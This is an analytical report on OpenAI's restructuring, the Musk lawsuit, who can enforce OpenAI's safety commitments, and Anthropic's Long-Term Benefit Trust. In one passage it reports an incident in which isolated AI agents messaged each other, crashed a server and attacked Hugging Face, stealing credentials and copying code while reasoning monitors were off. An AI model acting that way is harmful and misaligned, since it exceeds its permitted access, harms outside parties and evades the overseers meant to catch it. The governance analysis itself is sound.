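If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have lost $3.3 trillion. The warrant would hardly help, because it starts to pay only after the share price has risen more than tenfold, and the recapitalisation valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. If OpenAI had issued many new shares in the meantime, it would have to be worth even more than $5 trillion before the warrant paid anything.

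Nobody knew what OpenAI would eventually be worth, and this uncertainty made the nonprofit's old claim more valuable than it appears from the company's value in October 2025. That value was slightly less than $541 billion, so the exchange may look fair on these assumptions. Suppose instead that OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth nothing or $1 trillion, which averages $500 billion. The old claim would pay nothing or $600 billion, an average of $300 billion, while the new shares would pay nothing or $260 billion, an average of $130 billion. The old claim was something like a stock option, which gains from very good outcomes but loses nothing more once the value falls below a certain level.

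In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses the financial columnist Matt Levine's lower estimate of the capped claims, $272 billion. On that estimate, the restructuring leaves the nonprofit worse off if the company is worth more than about $368 billion. At a value of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had $228 billion under the old structure, compared with $130 billion under the new one. At $1 trillion, it would have had $728 billion, compared with $260 billion. Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares.

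### Would capped shares have raised the money?

The comparison so far assumes that OpenAI would have been worth the same without the restructuring, which its lawyers dispute. They told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual equity, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure would soon change. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. If OpenAI had lost that money and fallen behind, a claim on profits above the caps might have been worth nothing.

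In the example, if the new arrangement leads to a company worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion. It would have got more under the old one unless the caps had held OpenAI's value below $1.7 trillion, about a third as much. If the new arrangement leads to a company worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gains from the change as long as the caps would have held that value below $660 billion, about two-thirds as much. OpenAI's reply is therefore quite plausible if one expects moderate success, but harder to accept if one expects AGI to create the enormous wealth that OpenAI has predicted.

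Mowshowitz accepts that new investors may have insisted on uncapped shares, but asks why OpenAI also had to lift the caps on money it had already received. He doubts that earlier investors would have asked for a refund, since the company's value had risen from less than $200 billion when they invested to $500 billion. This is a strong objection to the claim that fundraising required the whole exchange, but a weaker one to the claim that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent. Fortune (2025) describes the nearly year-long negotiations with Microsoft as the main obstacle to the restructuring.

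### What Microsoft received

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and its 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. The San Francisco Foundation's petition, drawing on press reports, puts the cap on Microsoft's share of profits from its $10 billion investment at $92 billion. If that cap was right and had not risen, Microsoft's new shares were already worth more than that investment could have paid under the old terms.

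Mowshowitz suspects that Microsoft also received part of the nonprofit's share. Microsoft had previously held 32.5%, not counting recent funding rounds. If every other owner had given up the same proportion of its stake to make up the Foundation's 26%, Microsoft would have ended up with about 24% instead of 27%. But this assumes that the 32.5% was calculated without counting the nonprofit's stake. If that stake was already counted, the sale of new shares could account for the whole fall to 27%.

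In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, among other things, though OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. OpenAI's board could previously end Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI, but an independent panel must now verify any declaration.

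The panel makes it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI merely to escape a contract. But the public lost OpenAI's earlier promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and no shareholding replaces that. Under the old licence, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain calls the change "a poignant loss", though it accepts that such a right would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

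### Gain or theft?

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit controlled the company through its own board | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | Never by default | On safety and security |
| The nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2%, reportedly | Perhaps 9–19% | 26% |
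| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | No special claim | No special claim, but a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond safety decisions |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the outcome with different alternatives. OpenAI intended to end nonprofit control, and Jennings and Bonta got it to keep that control, add a veto on releases and accept regular meetings with California's attorney general. They avoided a lawsuit that might have lasted years and that they might have lost. Mowshowitz compares the improvement to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

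The exchange was not theft in the ordinary sense. The nonprofit's board approved it unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers, two attorneys general reviewed it, and Altman reportedly took no shares. The accusation that the directors sold the nonprofit's property too cheaply is much harder to dismiss. They held that property for the public, and nearly all of them would also direct the company whose other shareholders benefited. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and Bonta's agreement relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither the size of the old caps nor the formula for the warrant is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the terms were fair.

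The critics disagree about control. Mowshowitz is "reasonably happy" with the new safety powers and thinks they would matter more than the money if they lasted. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter later testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, which is some evidence against the strongest form of Weissman's claim.

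The old structure may also be a misleading standard. It gave the nonprofit complete authority on paper, yet the board could not keep Altman out of his job for a week. A narrower power to stop a particular release might be easier to use, because the committee would not have to remove a popular chief executive or threaten the value of everyone's shares. Mowshowitz worries that control will continue to erode, since people with a lot of money at stake will always have a reason to weaken it. The recapitalisation strengthened that reason, because the investors and employees who own most of OpenAI now gain from every rise in its value, with no cap.

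## Who can enforce OpenAI's promises after the restructuring

If most of OpenAI's owners have a reason to weaken its promises about safety and its mission, someone else must enforce them. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that the leading AI companies, despite their different legal structures, all settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If that is even partly right, the value of the promises OpenAI made in October 2025 depends on how well they are enforced.

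| Who might enforce | What they can see | What they can demand | What they can impose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation's board | Nearly everything, because most of its members also direct the company | Information, staff and resources | Removal of the company's directors |
| Its Safety and Security Committee | The company's safety work, if staff report it | Safety measures, or more evidence before a release | A halt to a release |
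| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | What OpenAI tells them at regular meetings; notice of major changes | Documents, through an investigation | Nothing directly; they must go to court |
| Shareholders | Company reports, and some records on request | That directors balance the three interests | Removal of directors by a two-thirds vote |
| Donors | What OpenAI publishes, unless they sue | That OpenAI respects any terms attached to their gifts | Nothing directly; they must go to court |
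| Staff | Much of the daily work | Nothing formally | Resignations, or reports to regulators |
| The public | What OpenAI publishes | Nothing | Nothing in court; only boycotts and votes |

The groups with the most information about OpenAI and the most power to enforce its promises also have the closest ties to the company. The public, which OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit, has the least power.

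### Why the public cannot sue

To have a claim heard in court, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring it. OpenAI's nonprofit must benefit all of humanity, but being one of those intended beneficiaries does not give a person standing to sue it for failing.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* explains who can enforce a charitable trust in California. Until 1964, only the attorney general could. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public.

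This fear is reasonable, because if anyone could sue, a charity might spend its donations fighting political opponents, competitors and people with baseless claims. But under the rule, the broader a charity's purpose, the fewer people can sue to enforce it. An almshouse resident can sometimes show a special interest in how the trustees run it, but nobody can claim a special interest in a benefit meant for everyone.

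*Holt* may matter more to OpenAI's directors. In that case, a minority of a college's trustees sued over what the majority was doing. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other nine could outvote them, but under the reasoning in *Holt* the two could probably sue.

Donors can sometimes sue too. In a 2005 case, a court allowed a claim by a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and lung surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support scientific research. The donor complained that the university had not hired anyone qualified. But a donor who attaches no clear terms to a gift has much less to enforce. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), compared such a donor to a parent who cannot control whether a grown child chooses social justice or investment banking.

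### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for its offices until September 2020. His federal lawsuit, filed in August 2024, argued that these gifts had created a charitable trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he claimed to have given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source.

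Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching this trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive about $150 billion, OpenAI to return to nonprofit status, and both men to be removed from their roles.

In its October 2025 motion to stop the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money but usually follow the donor's advice. Gonzalez Rogers held that he could still sue. If OpenAI had won the argument about standing, donors who use such funds might have had to leave enforcement to the attorneys general.

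The evidence on the merits was mixed. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". He also wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to it, because that would be a lie if they became a for-profit three months later. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

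The trial lasted three weeks but did not settle that question. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*).

The time limits were two and three years, depending on the claim, so Musk needed to show that he had no reason to sue before August 2022 on one claim and August 2021 on the other. He testified that he had realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this hard to reconcile with his old tweets and emails. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

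Some evidence also favoured Musk. Gonzalez Rogers noted in her order that nothing suggested Altman had told Musk the size of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company.

### A technicality, or a verdict on Musk's story?

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, not whether they had. The jury did not find that they had stolen one, and Daily Journal reports that it never got past the first question on the verdict form. The newspaper quotes OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, as replying, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He also called the lawsuit an "after-the-fact contrivance".

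Savitt is right that the finding was about more than dates. Jurors who thought Musk had known enough to sue years earlier must have rejected his claim that he discovered the deception late, which was an important part of his story. But people can know about a wrong for years before they complain, and the delay doesn't make it less wrong. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, makes the same distinction and adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's rules.

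The verdict did not settle whether the early gifts created a trust or, if they did, whether OpenAI broke it in 2019 or 2025. On the day he lost, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying the precedent would let people "loot charities".

Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the question of when Musk should have sued is factual, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had misused a charity's property.

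California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more time to sue than Musk had, because state law allows his office ten years to bring a case over charitable property. The office could in principle still challenge the 2019 transfer of assets. But Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 and agreed six months later not to oppose the recapitalisation, so a challenge now seems unlikely.

The lawsuit made public Brockman's notes, sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal and the terms of Microsoft's capped investments. Those terms capped Microsoft's returns at $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and initially $60 billion on its 2023 investment. The caps total $92 billion, the figure that OpenAI's critics had attributed to the 2023 investment alone.

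Yet Musk, who forced these disclosures, owned a competing AI company. The law bars the public from bringing such claims partly to protect charities from hostile litigants, but Musk could sue because he had once been a donor. Someone harmed by an OpenAI model could not have brought the same claim.

### The record since October 2025

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. The campaign could confirm that OpenAI was complying with only five of them. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its judgements are not neutral, but its difficulty in finding evidence suggests that compliance is hard to check from public information.

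**Halting releases.** Zico Kolter's safety committee formally requested two delays. He testified that it had caused others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted. This is the best evidence that the Foundation's control has some effect. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the committee is not known to have stopped any release permanently.

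The most serious safety failure of the year, the Hugging Face incident, involved models that OpenAI had not released. In May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during training and testing began exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

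About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The systems that monitor the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the warning signs. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could have stepped in, but only if staff had told it what was happening. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

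The incident also shows how hard it would be to enforce the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The rule binds the company's directors, but employees made many of the decisions that led to the attack. To prove a breach, an attorney general might have to show that the directors knew about the warning signs and let the tests continue for the sake of profit.

OpenAI has had two sets of safety rules since May 2026. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers models used inside the company and requires OpenAI to work with outside evaluators. The newer Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models that OpenAI releases and only states that the company "may" seek outside input. California can penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework are harder to enforce.

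**Independent directors.** OpenAI had to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. It appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September. The campaign scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing looks convenient, but Christiano has the expertise the Foundation most needed.

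The other nine directors still sit on both boards. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The scorecard also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed about two months after the memorandum with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Such interests matter more than usual when the board decides for itself which of its members are independent, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

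OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due by about the same date. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December. The campaign had asked that the report explain which decisions count as safety decisions, how the committee had used its powers and what staff the company had given the committee. Without the report, the public has no account from OpenAI of how it measures its progress.

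OpenAI's actions have answered some of the criticism. In August, it slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, partly on site. These assessors have technical skills that Kolter's part-time committee may lack, and the programme has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI chose them for a voluntary pilot, so they have no power comparable to the committee's veto.

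### Can an attorney general stand in for the public?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue without showing any special interest, and in 2025 they got OpenAI to keep nonprofit control. The company's senior executives must now be available to meet them at least quarterly, and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation failed to remove directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. By early September 2026, California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident.

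An attorney general can subpoena OpenAI's records, but finding experts to interpret them is a problem. The state can hire experts at OpenAI's expense only to assess major changes that require notice, such as a sale of control. That right doesn't extend to assessing whether OpenAI should have resumed a test on 7 July. Lawyers and bankers can judge whether a charity received a fair price, as Delaware's did in 2025, but few people outside the leading AI companies can judge whether a new model's test environment is secure.

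Elections are a weak check on how well the attorneys general supervise OpenAI. California and Delaware together have about 40 million inhabitants, half a percent of the world's population. Their voters choose an attorney general every four years and weigh many other issues, such as crime and consumer fraud. Nobody has published what the officials and OpenAI discuss at their meetings, so even a voter who cares about AI cannot tell whether the supervision is any good. The memorandum also commits the nonprofit to holding its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians, which fits awkwardly with a mission to benefit everyone.

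A company can also put pressure on the officials who supervise it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. But jobs and tax revenue still feature in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed. Moving would not free the nonprofit from its charitable purpose, and Delaware would keep its authority over a nonprofit incorporated there. The threat is mainly political, because an attorney general who drives out a large employer may lose votes at the next election.

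Officials outside California and Delaware have also begun to scrutinise OpenAI. In August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. These officials answer to many more people than the officials of California and Delaware do, and they can act against deception or harm to consumers. But they are not parties to the restructuring agreements and cannot enforce OpenAI's mission.

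An attorney general is a reasonable substitute for the public when OpenAI wants to sell control or rewrite its mission, because such changes are rare, involve legal documents and require notice. But safety decisions are made every day inside the company, and an attorney general will usually learn of a bad one only after it has caused harm.

### How a stock market listing would change enforcement

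On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which puts the company's value at $852 billion. Not For Private Gain cites reports that the listing could come in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would allow more people to hold OpenAI to account. OpenAI would have to publish quarterly accounts, and investors could sue if it misled them about its safety record. Shareholders would need a stake of $2 million to sue over the balancing duty, down from about $17 billion at that valuation. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before the listing. Most new shareholders would probably care more about their returns than about the mission,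 but a safety failure that OpenAI had concealed could cost them money.

A public listing would also make the restructuring harder to reverse. OpenAI's present investors are mostly large companies, funds and employees who knew about its unusual structure. Once pension funds and small savers owned shares as well, a court that ordered OpenAI to return to nonprofit status, as Musk wanted, could wipe out part of their savings. Judges and elected officials would be reluctant to cause such losses. The attorneys general will therefore have more influence before the shares go on sale than afterwards.

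They would get 21 days' notice if the listing reduced the Foundation's special voting rights. The safety committee's right to approve the company's actions is in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published, and Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that this right would survive a listing. US law generally requires companies to disclose their important contracts when they sell shares to the public, so the prospectus might be the public's first chance to read which actions the committee can block.

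## Can trustees without shares restrain a listed company? Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still deciding when to list. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its main safeguard against pressure from investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company designed for itself.

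### The design of 2023

The trust first appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", and took its present form in 2023. Anthropic said that year that five trustees with no financial interest in the company would hold a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect and remove some of the directors. That power would grow with time and as the company raised money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. Anthropic also created a board seat for its newer investors.

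Most private trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children of a dead parent, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, set up to serve a purpose rather than beneficiaries. The English judges in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* refused to uphold a trust of this kind because nobody could enforce it. Delaware's statute solves this by allowing the trust agreement to specify who can enforce the trust. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's agreement gives this right to the company, which the trustees oversee, and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Members of the public therefore cannot sue the trustees.

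The trustees' purpose matches the company's. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. So the directors they elect must weigh the financial cost of delaying a dangerous model, a cost that OpenAI Group's directors must disregard.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new ones since. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. They receive pay but no shares. They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

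The trustees' power over any particular decision is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the company's stock market filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected. They do get advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

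### Why Anthropic wanted such a trust

Anthropic bases its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who did not agree to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but someone who might die in an attack planned with an AI model cannot. The larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public, and it thinks the externalities of AI may be the largest yet.

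Being a PBC solves only part of this problem, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The trust is meant to be "a different kind of stockholder", giving most directors a reason to take the public's interests seriously. This directly answers Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection that directors favour whoever elects them.

Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme events rather than in ordinary business, where it thinks profit and public benefit usually go together. The trustees could, for example, make sure the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign states, even if a rival then reached the market first.

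This plan could fail because people may not recognise an extreme event until it is over. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of weeks of decisions that OpenAI's staff treated as routine, including restarting a test after a server crash. Trustees who wait for a crisis might hear of it too late to do anything except replace directors.

### Five classes of share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give the founders control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of shares.

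| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the remaining directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
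| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |

New shares cannot dilute the Class F vote. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority on how to cast it, the votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

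The founders' voting power does not depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own nearly 1.7 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic and more than the public bought in the offering. If they give away 80% of their shares as promised, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

The seven founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. An eighth cofounder, Ben Mann, has no part in the founders' vote. When Dina (2026) reported the omission in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

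### What a fifth of the Class A shares can decide

Suppose a group of pension funds buys a fifth of all Class A shares. Its part of the general vote is:

0.20 × 49.9% = 9.98%

The funds have no vote on the trust's directors. They can vote on the remaining seats, but the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would outvote them even if every other Class A holder joined them. The filing warns buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

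The funds would count for more if the founders were deadlocked, because Class F would then follow the split among Class A holders. If all those holders voted, the funds would in effect have:

9.98% + (0.20 × 50.1%) = 20%

Even then the founders could vote their own 1.7 billion Class A shares as they liked. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

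### Who can change or abolish the trust?

The 2023 design allowed three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" in case it had got the experimental structure wrong.

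Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of an earlier charter, puts the stockholders' threshold at 75% before November 2024 and 85% afterwards. An alternative route required, among other things, the support of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. With an 85% threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the main route.

By early October 2026, the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

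The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This fits with Class E, which gives employees a vote on specified protections and little else. Overruling the trust may be a narrower power than abolishing it, and how easily anyone could use that power depends on what proportion of the employees' votes it requires.

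If Mowshowitz is right, outside shareholders can neither remove the trust when the founders want to keep it nor save it when the founders and staff agree to overrule it. With an 85% threshold for the general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would have needed another 34.9 percentage points, about 70% of the Class A vote, so large investors could have defended the trust against Anthropic's own management. Few would have wanted to block a change that raised profits, but some might have objected to one that left the founders unsupervised.

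### The trustees and the directors they chose

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed to list.

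Paul Christiano, the only AI safety researcher among the original five trustees, left in April 2024 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given its members. Bernanke knows more than almost anyone about making decisions in a crisis with poor information. But none of the four trustees is an expert on whether a model's test results justify delaying its release, so they depend on what the company and outside advisers tell them.

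A defender could reply that trustees only need to choose good directors. In early October 2026, loops listed the trust's choices as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, by inference, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of them made his name in AI safety either, though they have run or advised very large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has to prove its products are safe before it sells them.

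These appointments are the clearest evidence of the trustees' influence. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks, but outsiders cannot tell whether this advice has ever changed the leaders' minds.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. It can choose four of the seven directors, but Jay Kreps, one of its earlier choices, resigned in May 2026 and his seat was still empty five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote the managers they were supposed to oversee.

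The trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own. The founders gained a seat through the listing. Preferred shareholders used to elect Razavi, but that seat is now decided by the general vote, which the founders control.

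### Is the trust powerless?

In May 2024, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' safety practices, argued that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent but had not published the details, so it had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch also argued that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust might let them interfere with it in other ways.

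The worry about enforcement is probably the weaker one, because a court would normally hear such a claim only if the trustees had broken the trust's own rules. The trust also has power even though investors could override it, just as companies have to obey regulators even though parliaments can abolish most of them. Investors who wanted to remove the trustees would have to organise a very large vote, and by then the trustees might already have replaced a director. The trustees could also explain publicly what the investors were trying to force through.

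The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. More than two years later, Loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a voting agreement that might constrain how the trust chooses directors. A company that names humanity as its beneficiary has a good reason to publish the rules meant to protect people. Investors need the same information, because they cannot judge how much profit the trustees could sacrifice unless they know how the trustees could be stopped.

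### Guardians who do too little, or too much

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. They found only three companies that had given guardians this power over outside investors despite a sharp conflict between the investors' interests and the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a foundation, does not count because the foundation's aims are much closer to those of the other shareholders.

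Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter cite Tallarita's 2023 article on OpenAI, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, which argued that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash. Guardians who scare off investors may leave the company unable to pay for its next model.

Tallarita's argument has less force for Anthropic in the short run than it did for OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of what it then raised. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, so the trustees could upset investors for some time before the money ran out. But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power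 and infrastructure. It cannot pay that without enormous revenue or new investors, and a long delay in releasing models would put both at risk.

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can tie their pay to how well they serve humanity, because nobody can measure that. Guardians might therefore harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

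Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a separate board with independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

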